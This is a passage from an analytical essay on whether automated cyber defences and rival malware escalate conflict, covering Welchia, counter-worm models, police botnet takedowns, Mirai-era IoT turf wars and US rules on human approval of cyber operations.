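Small messages are also harder on routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, because much of a router's work depends on the number of messages, not the number of bytes. A full 45-megabit line carries 3,750 messages of 1,500 bytes a second, but about 61,000 messages of 92 bytes. Cisco warned that some routers did extra work for the first message to each new destination. Welchia worked through long lists of addresses, so a large share of its messages were the first to a new destination. Many of the addresses did not exist, and routers could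 use up more capacity sending back error messages.

Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* gives another explanation, that too many computers on the same network were downloading the patch at once. This may have contributed at first. The replacement files for Windows 2000 that Griffith lists total about 1.6 megabytes, so a thousand computers could have downloaded them over the 45-megabit line in about five minutes. But at the assumed rate, a copy of Welchia would send more data in pings within a minute than it downloaded for the patch, and the pings continued long after the download finished.

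After a copy of Welchia had removed Blaster and patched its host computer, it kept searching for other computers by pinging addresses at full speed. The harm therefore kept growing after most of the benefit had been gained.

### What stopped working

The Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a network that the contractor EDS ran for the US Navy, had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised the worm. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch for about a month and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. A Navy spokeswoman told IT World Canada that Welchia struck at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August. The antivirus company Symantec released an update that recognised Welchia late that night. By then Welchia's pings had used up so much network capacity that EDS had trouble distributing the update, according to French (2003), in *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet*.

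Accounts differ on how much of the network was unusable. On 21 August, in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, Weaver (2003) passed on a report that put the figure at three quarters. Kennedy, in *Navy command engages in info warfare campaign*, later wrote that Welchia had disrupted about two thirds of some 100,000 computers and that clearing it took about two days. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reported that web services had nearly stopped on 50,000 computers, or roughly half, at a time when the network had 96,815 users. EDS admitted only to intermittent delays in e-mail and in access to shared drives, while Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* called the incident the network's first serious shutdown.

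Some of these accounts are compatible. If a computer could still run its own programs but could not load a web page, EDS would have counted it as working, while Kennedy would have counted it as disrupted. EDS also had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and the three-quarters figure was early and second-hand. The best-supported conclusion is that at least half of the users lost normal network service for up to two days. The worm affected only the unclassified part of the network, and the Navy did not shut the network down.

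Captain Chris Christopher, a senior official of the intranet, told Route Fifty that he wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. The Navy had waited because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia installed the same patch on other people's computers without testing it first.

Air Canada's check-in counters and call centres were hit on Tuesday 19 August, but its flight operations were not, according to The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*. Staff in Vancouver checked passengers in by hand. In Kentucky, Welchia interfered with state computers that handled food stamps and child support. At Oakland University in Michigan, a storm of pings "effectively stopped all traffic", Rowe (2003) told other universities in *Re: Urgent: Welchi/Nachi worm and ICMP*, although a recent power blackout had added to the trouble. Staff at the University of California,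 Davis, were looking for infected machines by their unusually heavy ping traffic, according to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*.

Five weeks later, Welchia reached the US State Department. On 23 September, the system that checks visa applicants against records of criminals and suspected terrorists was down from noon until 9 p.m. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported that the government briefly could not issue visas anywhere in the world.

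Accounts also conflict on whether the worm reached the visa system. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports a department spokesperson as saying that staff had detected it there. But a spokeswoman, Mary Swann, denied this in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* and said the department had cut the system off purely as a precaution. If Swann was right, the defenders' own decision stopped the visas, much as trading firms' safety pauses removed buyers from the stock market in 2010. The decision may still have been sensible, since an infection in the visa system could have taken longer to clear.

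Network operators could block Welchia more easily than they could repair infected machines. The worm attacked only addresses that answered its pings, so a router that discarded every 92-byte ping stopped both the extra traffic and the spread. But a Windows tool for tracing network faults used pings of the same size, and Cisco warned that the filter would disable it. Welchia's expiry date was no help in August because it was more than four months away and networks were failing within hours.

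### Blaster did not fight back

Welchia reacted to Blaster by deleting it, but Blaster had no routine for detecting Welchia or responding to it, so there was no feedback loop between the two worms. In Richardson's equations, Blaster's response coefficient was zero, which made the gain zero.

The Navy's experience is the clearest evidence that a defensive program can do the damage itself. Welchia brought much of the Navy's new intranet to a near standstill, even though none of the computers on it had caught Blaster. Welchia's searching did not depend on how many Blaster infections it found.

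Blaster may have obstructed Welchia by accident. Weaver thought, but was not certain, that Blaster crashed the vulnerable part of Windows as it broke in, which would have kept other worms from using the same route. The crash would have happened even without Welchia. Restarting the computer would presumably have reopened the route.

So Welchia is a poor precedent for the exchange between Country A and Country B, but it points to a danger that can arise when only one side acts. A government might install a program on 100,000 of its own computers to search for a rival's hidden software. If each copy searched the whole network as fast as it could, the government could lose the use of that network in the middle of a crisis, even though the rival had done nothing.

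### The argument over counter-worms

People had written counter-worms before Welchia. *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* (Fisher, 2003) recounts that in 2001 a worm called Cheese tried to repair Linux computers infected by another worm, Li0n, and a second program tried to protect web servers from the Code Red worm. An earlier worm by the American hacker Max Butler closed a security hole but left back doors on the machines it repaired. When Welchia appeared, Meltzer had already prepared a conference talk on the history of such programs (*msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, 2003).

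Four months before Welchia, Rapoza (2003) had argued for defensive worms in *Up With Good Worms*. He pointed to tens of thousands of hijacked computers whose owners had ignored patches for months or years. In his view, these owners had given up responsibility for their machines and were endangering everyone else. He opposed vigilante worms like Cheese, but thought a trusted body could release carefully reviewed worms with expiry dates and limits on the traffic they produced. He answered the usual objection, that a review would take too long, by arguing that most worms use old security holes, which leaves plenty of time.

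Welchia had an expiry date but evidently no adequate limit on traffic, so its failure does not refute Rapoza's proposal. The Navy is a better counterexample to his view that owners of unpatched machines are negligent, since it was testing the patch but had not yet installed it. An outside body scanning for unpatched machines could not have told the Navy's computers from abandoned ones.

Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, objected to counter-worms on the day Welchia appeared. He wrote that they are plainly illegal and come too late. Someone has to build, test and release the counter-worm, and by then any competently written worm has spread everywhere and done its damage. If the defenders are ready beforehand, they could use automatic updates instead. The first worm can also block later worms from using the same hole, as Slammer did by keeping the vulnerable program too busy to accept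 another intruder.

Three years later Weaver and Ellis simulated such a race. They assumed 300,000 vulnerable computers and two worms, with each copy of either worm trying 200 random addresses a second. If the defenders released the counter-worm when the first worm held only 30 computers, it saved less than 3 per cent of the vulnerable computers in the median run. Even if both worms started together, the counter-worm would save only half of them on average.

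Weaver and Ellis also worried about false alarms. The best worm detectors they knew of raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. If each alarm automatically released a counter-worm, the defence would cause hundreds of pointless outbreaks a year. Even a counter-worm that a government had approved could cross a border, break another country's laws and damage its computers. They warned that the other country might see this as an act of war and retaliate. A single defensive program would then have caused an escalation without any program on the other side responding to it.

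### Modelling the contest

Nicol and Liljenstam's *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* considers a possibility that the race leaves out, that a counter-worm may also remove the first worm from machines already infected. They modelled four active defences. According to *Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms*, two of these were predator worms, called "nullifying" and "sniper", and Nicol and Liljenstam measured the number of computers protected, the total bandwidth used and the peak rate of searching. Their main mathematical result is that the defences can be ranked strictly by their ability to fight a worm. Their earlier paper, *Comparing passive and active worm defenses* (2004), compared such methods with passive ones that only block or slow a worm.

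A simple model of the same general kind shows why removal matters. Let s be the share of vulnerable computers that neither worm has reached, i the share that the first worm holds, and p the share that the counter-worm holds. Both worms spread at the same rate, β. If the counter-worm can enter only untouched computers, the shares change as follows:

ds/dt = −βs(i + p)

di/dt = βsi

dp/dt = βsp

The last two equations have the same form, so the ratio of i to p never changes. If the first worm holds 30 computers when the counter-worm starts with one, the first worm will always hold 30 times as many. The counter-worm therefore ends with one computer in 31, or 3.2 per cent, which is close to what Weaver and Ellis found.

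If the counter-worm can also take over computers from the first worm, the last two equations become:

di/dt = βsi − βip

dp/dt = βsp + βip

With Weaver and Ellis's numbers, the first worm's share of computers peaks at about 70 per cent some 13 minutes after the counter-worm's release, then falls below 1 per cent about eight minutes later as the counter-worm clears it. A worm that steals or erases files could still do its harm on most computers before the counter-worm removed it.

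It does not reduce the load on the network, though. Adding the equations for i and p gives d(i + p)/dt = βs(i + p) in both versions, so the total number of searching computers grows exactly as if a single worm had started with 31 copies. After the first worm has disappeared, 300,000 copies of the counter-worm together still send 60 million probes a second. Welchia was worse than this model because each copy searched faster than a copy of Blaster.

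Rapoza's limit on traffic would help with that, but only for cleaning up. A counter-worm that searched at a tenth of the first worm's speed would be useless for preventing infections, because it would have only two or three copies by the time the first worm had infected nearly every computer. Even if it could remove the first worm, it would need about two and a half hours to reach half of the computers. A few hours' delay would hardly have mattered against a worm like Blaster, which had been spreading for a week. Weaver's objection that counter-worms come too late is therefore strong for fast worms but weaker for slow ones that leave their victims open to repair.

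Nicol and Liljenstam thought active defence might suit dedicated networks belonging to a single company or government agency, where the legal problem largely disappears. Weaver and Ellis answer that anyone with authority over the machines can install ordinary patch-management software on them. Such software sends updates only to known computers, so it does not have to search for them. Patch management is the better option in most cases, although the Navy's contractor had trouble delivering an update over an already congested network.

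Patching also has to start early. In the model from *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, the total number of computers a worm infects grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate. If each unit of that ratio multiplies the total by about 2.7, then doubling the patch rate to cut the ratio from 8 to 4 reduces the total by a factor of about 55.

### Removal by police and courts

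Governments have since removed malware from computers they did not own, but without releasing worms. They have usually used the malware's own connection to its operators. Infected machines regularly contact a control server for instructions, so an agency that takes over the server can instruct them to remove the malware. Nobody has to search for the machines, and the removal program does not copy itself.

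In January 2021 police from several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. The German federal police prepared a replacement program, and infected machines downloaded it as if it were a routine Emotet update. The program cut the criminals off at once but was not due to uninstall itself until 25 April. The police wanted that time to secure evidence and to find and warn the machines' owners.

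The security company Malwarebytes examined the replacement and found that its removal date was 25 April. Early reports had said 25 March because the code counted months from zero. Malwarebytes also found that the program tried to move the Emotet file to another folder and failed, so the file stayed on the disk but no longer ran. These errors were small, but they show that even a program police had time to prepare can contain mistakes. The replacement also did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, and criminals rebuilt the botnet that November.

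American agencies have sought court warrants. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete web shells (small programs that give an intruder remote control) from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange e-mail servers in the United States. The FBI sent each web shell a command to delete itself, identifying it by its exact location on the server. The agency did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so an owner who did nothing afterwards was still vulnerable.

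Removing PlugX, spying software that the US Justice Department attributed to hackers working for the Chinese government, took longer. The French security company Sekoia had gained control of an address that infected machines contacted, and it found a command that would make PlugX delete itself. French authorities led an international operation to use that command. The FBI tested it first and concluded that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States and was notifying the owners through their internet providers.

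The Justice Department did not mention any damage in its announcement, but it was describing its own government's operation. The command also could not reach unplugged USB drives. This version of PlugX spread through such drives, so an infected one could bring it back to a cleaned computer.

Each of these operations gave up speed for control. Welchia reached networks around the world within a day or so, while the American part of the PlugX operation took more than four months to clean fewer computers than the Navy alone had lost the use of in 2003. The FBI acted only on victims' machines within the United States, so China's own defences had nothing to react to. The Emotet replacement did cross borders. The Justice Department had counted more than 45,000 infected computers in the United States, and those that contacted the seized servers received a program written by foreign police. The American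 government was a partner in that operation, but a rival government that found foreign police software on its computers might have taken it for an attack.

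## Do programs fighting over the same machines escalate? Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot

Blaster did nothing to resist Welchia. The programs that competed for household devices from 2016 onwards were closer to a two-sided contest, because several of them removed rivals and blocked the route they had used to get in. But their automatic reactions to each other were simple and hardly changed. New tactics came from the programmers, who took days or months to write them.

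### Why household devices became contested

Security cameras, video recorders and home routers are small computers that are always online. Many came with a standard factory password that their owners never changed, and few installed updates automatically. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that there was no established way to warn the owners, because no public information shows who owns such a device.

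Mirai took advantage of this with a list of 62 factory logins. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses, tried ten logins from the list on any device that answered, and reported each success to a server. A separate program then logged in and installed Mirai, which added the device to the botnet.

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. At first it doubled in size every 75 minutes, slower than the Blaster worm, which had doubled every nine. In September it held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. On 21 September it hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, one of the largest attacks on record at the time.

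The contest became crowded after 30 September, when Mirai's source code appeared on a hacker forum and anyone could run a copy. Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, which suggests many separate operators. In October Dale Drew, chief security officer of the network company Level 3, spoke of "a turf war to get the most control over IoT devices", according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*. (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday devices with an internet connection.)

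By early 2018 the operators had few fresh devices left to find. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (2020), Griffioen and Christian Doerr used 7,500 honeypots, decoys that pose as vulnerable devices. Over six weeks the honeypots received 300 million login attempts from about 204,000 addresses and revealed 39 variants of Mirai. Griffioen's thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), gives the details and reports that 88.5 per cent of new infections were on devices that some program had already exploited. A variant could therefore grow mostly by taking devices from others.

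### Three ways to keep rivals out

Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so a restart removed it and left the device as vulnerable as before. While it ran, it shut down the remote-login services it had entered through. It also stopped any program it recognised as a rival, including other versions of Mirai.

These measures left a gap because Mirai looked for devices through two network ports but closed only one of them, and most of its descendants had the same flaw. Griffioen found 8.9 per cent of infected devices running more than one variant at the same time. Two variants, MASUTA and SORA, evidently avoided the problem, because no rival ever appeared on a device that either had infected.

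Hajime occupied devices without using them to attack anyone. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked it from December 2016 in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. Infected devices found and passed on updates through the same network that BitTorrent users rely on to share files, so there was no central server for police to seize. As soon as Hajime infected a device, it blocked four network ports, presumably to keep rivals out. When the study came out in 2019, Hajime had still done nothing but spread, and some people suspected that a well-meaning hacker had written it.

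Hajime did not repair the devices it occupied, however. Half of its infections lasted less than about five hours, which Herwig and colleagues take as a sign that devices often restarted and were infected again. Every infected device also checked for new instructions from Hajime's author at midnight, so a single update could have turned as many as 95,000 of them into a weapon.

BrickerBot made devices useless, even to their owners. The security company Radware described it in April 2017, after one of the company's decoy devices recorded nearly 1,900 attempts to disable it in four days. The program logged in with factory passwords, as Mirai did, then overwrote the device's storage and cut its internet connection. A skilled owner could sometimes reinstall the software, but most people would have had to buy a new device.

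BrickerBot's author, who called himself Janit0r, presented its attacks as a public service that manufacturers and internet providers had failed to perform. He said he had begun in November 2016, after the big Mirai attacks. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices. There is no good way to check the number, because from outside a destroyed camera looks the same as an unplugged one.

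### Harm to people outside the contest

On 26 November 2016 a variant of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. Over the next two days about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their connections or had trouble with them. Many also lost telephone and television service, which depended on the same router. According to Antonakakis and colleagues, the number of infected devices worldwide reached about 600,000 at the end of the month and then fell, probably because Deutsche Telekom quickly patched its routers.

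The outage is firmly linked to Mirai. It began just after the new scanning did, and a British man, Daniel Kaye, admitted the attack in a German court in 2017. It is less certain whether Mirai infected the routers. Antonakakis and colleagues write that the flaw let the botnet spread through them, but Deutsche Telekom said that the attempted infection failed but crashed them. If the company was right, hundreds of thousands of households lost service because a program was searching for new devices, much as Welchia's searching had stopped the Navy's network.

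Kaye does not seem to have been searching for routers to fight a rival botnet. A group of control servers that used the new flaw also directed 616 attacks at Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, more than at any other victim. More routers would have allowed larger attacks on a company whose competitor was paying for them, or on anyone else.

The evidence that BrickerBot caused outages is weaker. In April 2017 customers of Sierra Tel, a small provider in California, lost service when their modems stopped working, and some waited almost two weeks for a repair or replacement. Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network, but also that other malware had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the trouble. He also claimed a part in a similar modem failure that July at BSNL, a state-owned provider in India. The symptoms fit a program that destroys modems,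 but the attribution relies heavily on the claims of Janit0r, who was anonymous and wanted people to notice his work.

Attacks on one target also affected others. On 21 October 2016 a Mirai botnet disrupted Dyn, which helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues noticed that the operator had attacked PlayStation, Xbox and other game servers on the same day. The Dyn addresses under attack served PlayStation's network, so the attacker was probably targeting a games company and disrupted access to the other sites by accident.

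Mirai's search for new devices to infect put little strain on networks compared with Welchia's. The researchers estimate that most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes of search traffic a second, though they warn that this estimate is too low. At that rate, 600,000 devices would send about 1.2 gigabits a second, spread across the world. The devices were too weak, or their connections too slow, to strain networks the way a few hundred office computers infected with Welchia had in 2003.

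### Where the adaptation happened

A contest between programs can intensify because each program automatically changes its behavior in response to the other, or because people watch the results and write new code. The measurement studies by Antonakakis and colleagues, Griffioen, and Herwig and colleagues make it possible to distinguish the two causes.

| Event | Who or what acted | Timing |
|---|---|---|
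| Mirai stops a rival on a device it has entered | The program | On arrival |
| A variant retakes a device it has lost in a restart | Programs, perhaps with the operator's help | 1.5 hours later on average |
| Mirai gains its routine for aggressively killing rivals | Its authors | About eight weeks after launch |
| Mirai variants begin to exploit the router flaw of November 2016 | Their authors | About eight weeks after the source code appeared |
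| Mirai variants receive 48 new sets of logins | Their authors | Over 17 weeks |
| Hajime gains a way into a type of fibre-optic router | Its author | Ten days after the flaw became public |

The automatic reactions did not build on each other. When one variant stopped another on a device, the stopped variant's remaining copies went on as before, without searching faster, trying different logins or attacking the variant that had stopped it. The device stayed closed until its next restart, when the same routines ran again.

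The race after a restart does not favour escalation either. Suppose one variant holds 60,000 devices and another 20,000, and a tenth of each group restarts in a day. If each variant finds the restarted devices in proportion to its size, the larger one gains 6,000 and the smaller one 2,000, which is what each had lost. The contest could continue like this indefinitely without becoming more intense.

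Real variants did even less damage to one another than this suggests. Only about 28,000 of the 204,000 devices in Griffioen's data moved from one variant to another during the study. One reason is that a variant's server kept a list of the logins that had worked, so it could return to a lost device without guessing. Griffioen suspected that some operators' servers also monitored for devices that had dropped out and reinfected them at once, but could not prove it. That reaction would be automatic but fixed, and it would stop once the device was back.

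Some variants lost devices even when no rival took them. In one provider's network, infections by the variant MIORI lasted 106 minutes on average and those by MASUTA 32 minutes, while Hajime's lasted about nine times as long as the network's average. Griffioen thinks the malware itself often crashed devices. An operator who saw his botnet shrink could easily have mistaken the effects of his own code for an attack.

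The large changes followed human edits. MASUTA's author added a single login for an old video recorder, and in one day the variant gained 2,645 devices in Vietnam, growing from 810 to 3,455. The largest botnets mostly used logins their own authors had discovered, while authors of smaller ones freely copied logins from others, so a successful idea reached several competitors. This copying created a feedback loop, but it depended on people reading each other's code and deciding what to take.

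Hajime's history follows the same pattern. Its author pushed no updates between 30 October 2017 and 17 March 2018. In the following ten weeks, Herwig and colleagues downloaded 50 new configuration files, or about two every three days. One update exploited a flaw in MikroTik routers that a leak of CIA hacking tools had made public, and the number of active Hajime devices doubled almost immediately.

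So severity rose at human speed only in the sense that the malware's developers took days or months to prepare each move. Once released, the programs carried it out within hours. A defender who had watched the contest for weeks might still have had less than a day to respond to the next move, as Deutsche Telekom's customers did.

Changing the program quickly did not guarantee success either. One group of control servers that Antonakakis and colleagues tracked repeatedly added new passwords but ranked only 19th of 33 in activity. The busiest group, which carried out the attack on Dyn, showed no sign of changing its program.

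The operators also attacked each other's servers, which is the part of the record that looks most like escalation. Mirai floods targeted 47 of the 484 addresses of Mirai control servers. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted the servers into 93 groups by the commands they issued and found that 26 groups had been attacked at least once. But an attack on a rival's server required a command from a control server, and no known Mirai routine issued one in response to a device changing hands. The study also does not establish that one attack provoked the next. An operator might have been retaliating, removing a competitor or just testing the botnet.

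### A population that barely replaced itself

In early 2018, neither the number of infected devices nor the turnover was clearly rising, though at least one should have been if the contest was escalating. On an average day, about 27,200 devices became infected and about 26,800 became clean. Both numbers varied by more than 18,000 from day to day, so the difference of 400 could easily be chance.

Griffioen estimated that each infected device led to 1.0033 new infections on average. This reproduction number is similar to gain, but it measures how a worm spreads rather than how rivals react. At that rate the population would take about 210 rounds to double. Griffioen nevertheless concluded that the botnets were not self-sustaining and would die out if their operators stopped loading the malware onto devices from their own servers. The two findings are consistent if the estimate includes infections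 pushed from those servers. Individual variants sometimes surged for a few hours, which Griffioen attributed to such pushes and to restarts.

These numbers are the strongest argument for what BrickerBot's author did. Mirai searches at random, so its spread depends on how many vulnerable devices there are. Disabling 1 per cent of them would lower the reproduction number from 1.0033 to about 0.993, in theory turning slow growth into slow decline. The effect would also survive a restart, which Hajime's occupation of a device does not.

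Patching 1 per cent of the devices, or blocking outside access to them, would have the same effect without destroying anything. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 per cent, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some network operators had acted. Destroyed devices would also have vanished from the count, so BrickerBot could in principle have contributed. But a provider can block outside access for every customer at once and restore it if something goes wrong.

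Griffioen also tested a defence that does not tamper with other people's devices. Mirai tries to log in to anything that answers, so a decoy server can answer and keep the connection open for as long as possible, leaving the infected device less time to look for real victims. One decoy, which cost 35 euros a month, tied up 48 per cent of the devices infected with Mirai. Simulations suggested that a few thousand decoys could contain a botnet of this kind. But the decoys would not remove existing infections, and the malware's author could rewrite its search routine to avoid them.

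### Aisuru and its rivals

The same kind of contest continued in 2025 and 2026 with more devices and much larger attacks. The botnet Aisuru, which appeared in 2024, consisted mainly of routers, cameras and video recorders. In April 2025 its operators broke into an update server of the router maker Totolink, so routers that requested an update received malware. Estimates of the botnet's size that year ranged from 300,000 devices to as many as 4 million.

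In August 2025 American authorities took control of a competing botnet, Rapper Bot. Its devices were still vulnerable, and the remaining botnets soon divided up many of them. With the supply of devices still limited, removing one competitor mostly helped the others, as one would expect if nobody repaired the devices.

In the third quarter of 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from such floods, recorded one from Aisuru of 29.7 terabits a second. That is about 48 times the volume aimed at Krebs nine years earlier, or a doubling roughly every 19 months. Aisuru's floods were also large enough to slow connections for other customers of the internet providers whose networks they came from. The growth in attack size took years, and faster home connections and more numerous devices account for some of it.

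By January 2026 a related botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than 2 million devices, many of them Android television boxes. It reached devices behind home routers through services that rent out households' internet connections. After researchers made the method public, developers of competing botnets copied it. As in 2018, the botnets adapted because people borrowed from their competitors. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities seized servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad.

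### A state in the same contest

States also want some of these devices, because an intruder who works through a hijacked home router looks to the victim like an ordinary household. State hackers have used routers this way. A government that wanted to keep a rival from using the devices could occupy them as Hajime did, disable them as BrickerBot did, or repair them.

It would face several of the same problems. A program that ran only in memory would be erased at each restart and would have to reinfect the machine before its rival did. Its own errors could crash the routers, as MIORI's and MASUTA's may have done. If two governments competed for routers, most of the machines would belong to people in neither country, so the governments might do much of their damage in countries that had no part in the dispute. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 per cent of the infected devices on the day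 of the attack on Krebs, while half of Mirai's targets over the following months were in the United States.

Mirai's operators needed many devices and any camera would do, so losing a thousand was an ordinary business loss. A state's spy service may instead depend on a few routers in the right places. Losing those could end an operation that took months to prepare, which gives the service more reason to respond, but also a reason to respond quietly. A criminal who loses devices can look for more or flood a competitor's server, while a government can also expel diplomats, impose sanctions or attack something else.

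Governments are also held accountable for damage in a way that Janit0r never was. A government that permanently disabled 900,000 routers abroad to stop an attack could not restore them after learning that a hospital or an emergency line depended on them. The other country would have good grounds to call this an attack, whatever its purpose. Installing a patch without permission would still be an intrusion, but it would be much easier to explain.

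The criminals' programs did not automatically strike back when they lost devices. A state could write one that did, for example by flooding the control server of any program that takes more than 1,000 of its routers. Even if the rival had the same rule, it would not sustain an exchange, because a flood takes no routers. The exchange would continue only if the rival's program also struck back when it lost its server.

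## How much state cyber defences may do without a person

A program that floods a rival's server whenever the rival takes over too many routers would be easy to write. But the earlier cases matter for war only if governments let such programs act without a person's approval.

Automatic responses differ most in whose machines they affect. In order of increasing reach, a defensive program can:

1. block traffic at the edge of its own network;
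2. disconnect or shut down machines that its owner controls;
3. send alerts that other organisations' programs act on;
4. change privately owned machines in its own country;
5. act on systems abroad.

Premise 2 of the flash-war argument requires action on systems abroad, the kind of automatic action for which public evidence is weakest. The evidence is strongest for blocking, and most of it concerns the United States.

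### Blocking, isolating and warning

Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* describes an automated system on networks protected by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency. When the agency learns of an incoming threat, it passes the details to this system, which can block the traffic, slow it down or send unexpected responses back to the attacker. The account is good evidence of what the system can do, but weaker evidence of how often it acts or what its operators allow.

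Even a defence at the border can trigger a reaction from an attacker's program. A defence can end a suspicious connection by sending a reset, a message that tells the other computer to close it. If the attack program opened two new connections after every reset, and the defence reset each of those, 10 connections would become 10,240 after ten rounds. But this loop would run at the defender's border, and the defence could remove the trigger by discarding the traffic without replying.

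Schneier also writes that the NSA can inject responses onto the internet towards a target, including resets, redirected traffic and malicious code. Malicious code could do much more to the attacker's systems than a reset. It is not publicly known whether a program may send malicious code without a person's approval.

A government needs no outside permission to isolate its own machines. Wilson and Donnelly list automatic quarantine among existing tools, but governments seldom publish which of their networks use it. People made the decision in a well-known American case from 2008, when the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide after the US military found malicious code from one on both unclassified and classified systems of its Central Command. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the security researcher Kenneth Geers recount this in a chapter of Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber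 Conflict* (2017). A newer American power also depends on people. The National Law Review reports that a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-12 lets the NSA order any federal agency to take immediate action on a national security system.

A cyber defence can help protect other networks by sending them alerts, without having authority over their machines. In the NSA's system, for example, intelligence from one part of the agency changes what programs block elsewhere. In 2016 the US government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which agencies and companies exchange machine-readable warnings. Each recipient decides whether its programs block a listed address at once or wait for a person to check it.

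### Privately owned machines at home

American agencies have needed legal authority to change machines they do not own. Before the government could remove the Coreflood botnet's malware from infected computers in 2011, the Justice Department had to notify the users and the FBI had to get their authorisation, according to Feaver and Geers. The FBI later removed web shells and PlugX under court warrants.

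A court may approve removing one kind of malware from every computer that meets a description, and a program can still find the individual computers. People choose the malware, the command and the starting date. A program that decided by itself which new threats justified entering private computers would need much wider authority, and none of these operations is a precedent for that.

### MonsterMind

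The best-known claim that a state planned automatic counterattacks comes from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's secret documents in 2013. In 2014, he told Wired magazine about a program called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would constantly search internet traffic for patterns that indicated a foreign attack, and could counterattack without human involvement.

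Snowden worried that MonsterMind, the automated NSA program he described, might strike back at the wrong country. For example, someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the program might then hit a Russian hospital. He also objected that the NSA would need secret access to virtually all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

The strength of the evidence for MonsterMind is unclear. The Christian Science Monitor attributes Wired's report to interviews with Snowden, while SecurityWeek reported that a leaked document revealed the program. A document would be stronger evidence than one man's account, but a written plan would not prove that anyone finished the software. Wired described MonsterMind as "in the works". The NSA declined to discuss specifics and has never publicly confirmed that the program existed.

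If the NSA had completed MonsterMind as Snowden described it, the United States would have had a defence much like Country B's in the 2015 scenario. Snowden's claim is compatible with Defense One's statement, a year later, that automatic counterattacks were not American policy, because an agency can develop a tool before it has permission to use it, or without ever getting permission.

Snowden also said that the NSA had tried to hack a major router in Syria in 2012 and accidentally disabled it, which temporarily cut off the country's internet access. People ran that operation, but a program with the power to change foreign equipment could make the same mistake on a router that no person had chosen.

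### American rules in 2026

The main American rule on military cyber operations is NSPM-13, a classified presidential memorandum of 2018. It let the Defense Department and US Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Threat Beat's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that President Trump's second administration planned to re-examine the memorandum alongside a new cyber strategy. The Pentagon apparently still had the authority in September 2026, when its cyber chief, Katie Sutton, said it received far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could fulfil (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

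NSPM-13 is a form of pre-delegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine advance authority to act without a further decision from above. The known delegation is to people. An operation may start sooner because fewer officials have to agree, but someone in the military still decides to start it. It is not known whether the classified text also lets a commander approve a rule and leave the individual strikes to a program.

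The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Scharre helped to write, requires human judgement over the use of force but has exempted cyberweapons since 2012. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that another presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and kept commanders at every level personally accountable. If the update keeps the exemption, any requirement for a person to approve a cyber response has to come from other rules, many of them secret.

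The most detailed public rules cover a narrower programme. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, allows vetted American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, oversee the programme and must review every proposed operation. A company may not act until it receives written approval. The directors may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law.

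The memorandum directs officials to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate. Software could therefore draft a proposal or check a list of targets, but a company's software could not strike back on its own. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, also concludes that the memorandum seems to avoid authorising companies to hack back. Wiley adds that the approval process resembles the one in NSPM-13, which is indirect evidence that people approve military operations too.

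Human approval does not remove every risk of a clash between states. The White House excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, but officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A person could therefore carefully approve an operation against supposed criminals that hits a foreign spy service whose role American intelligence had missed. If that service's defences strike back automatically, the operation could trigger a counterattack.

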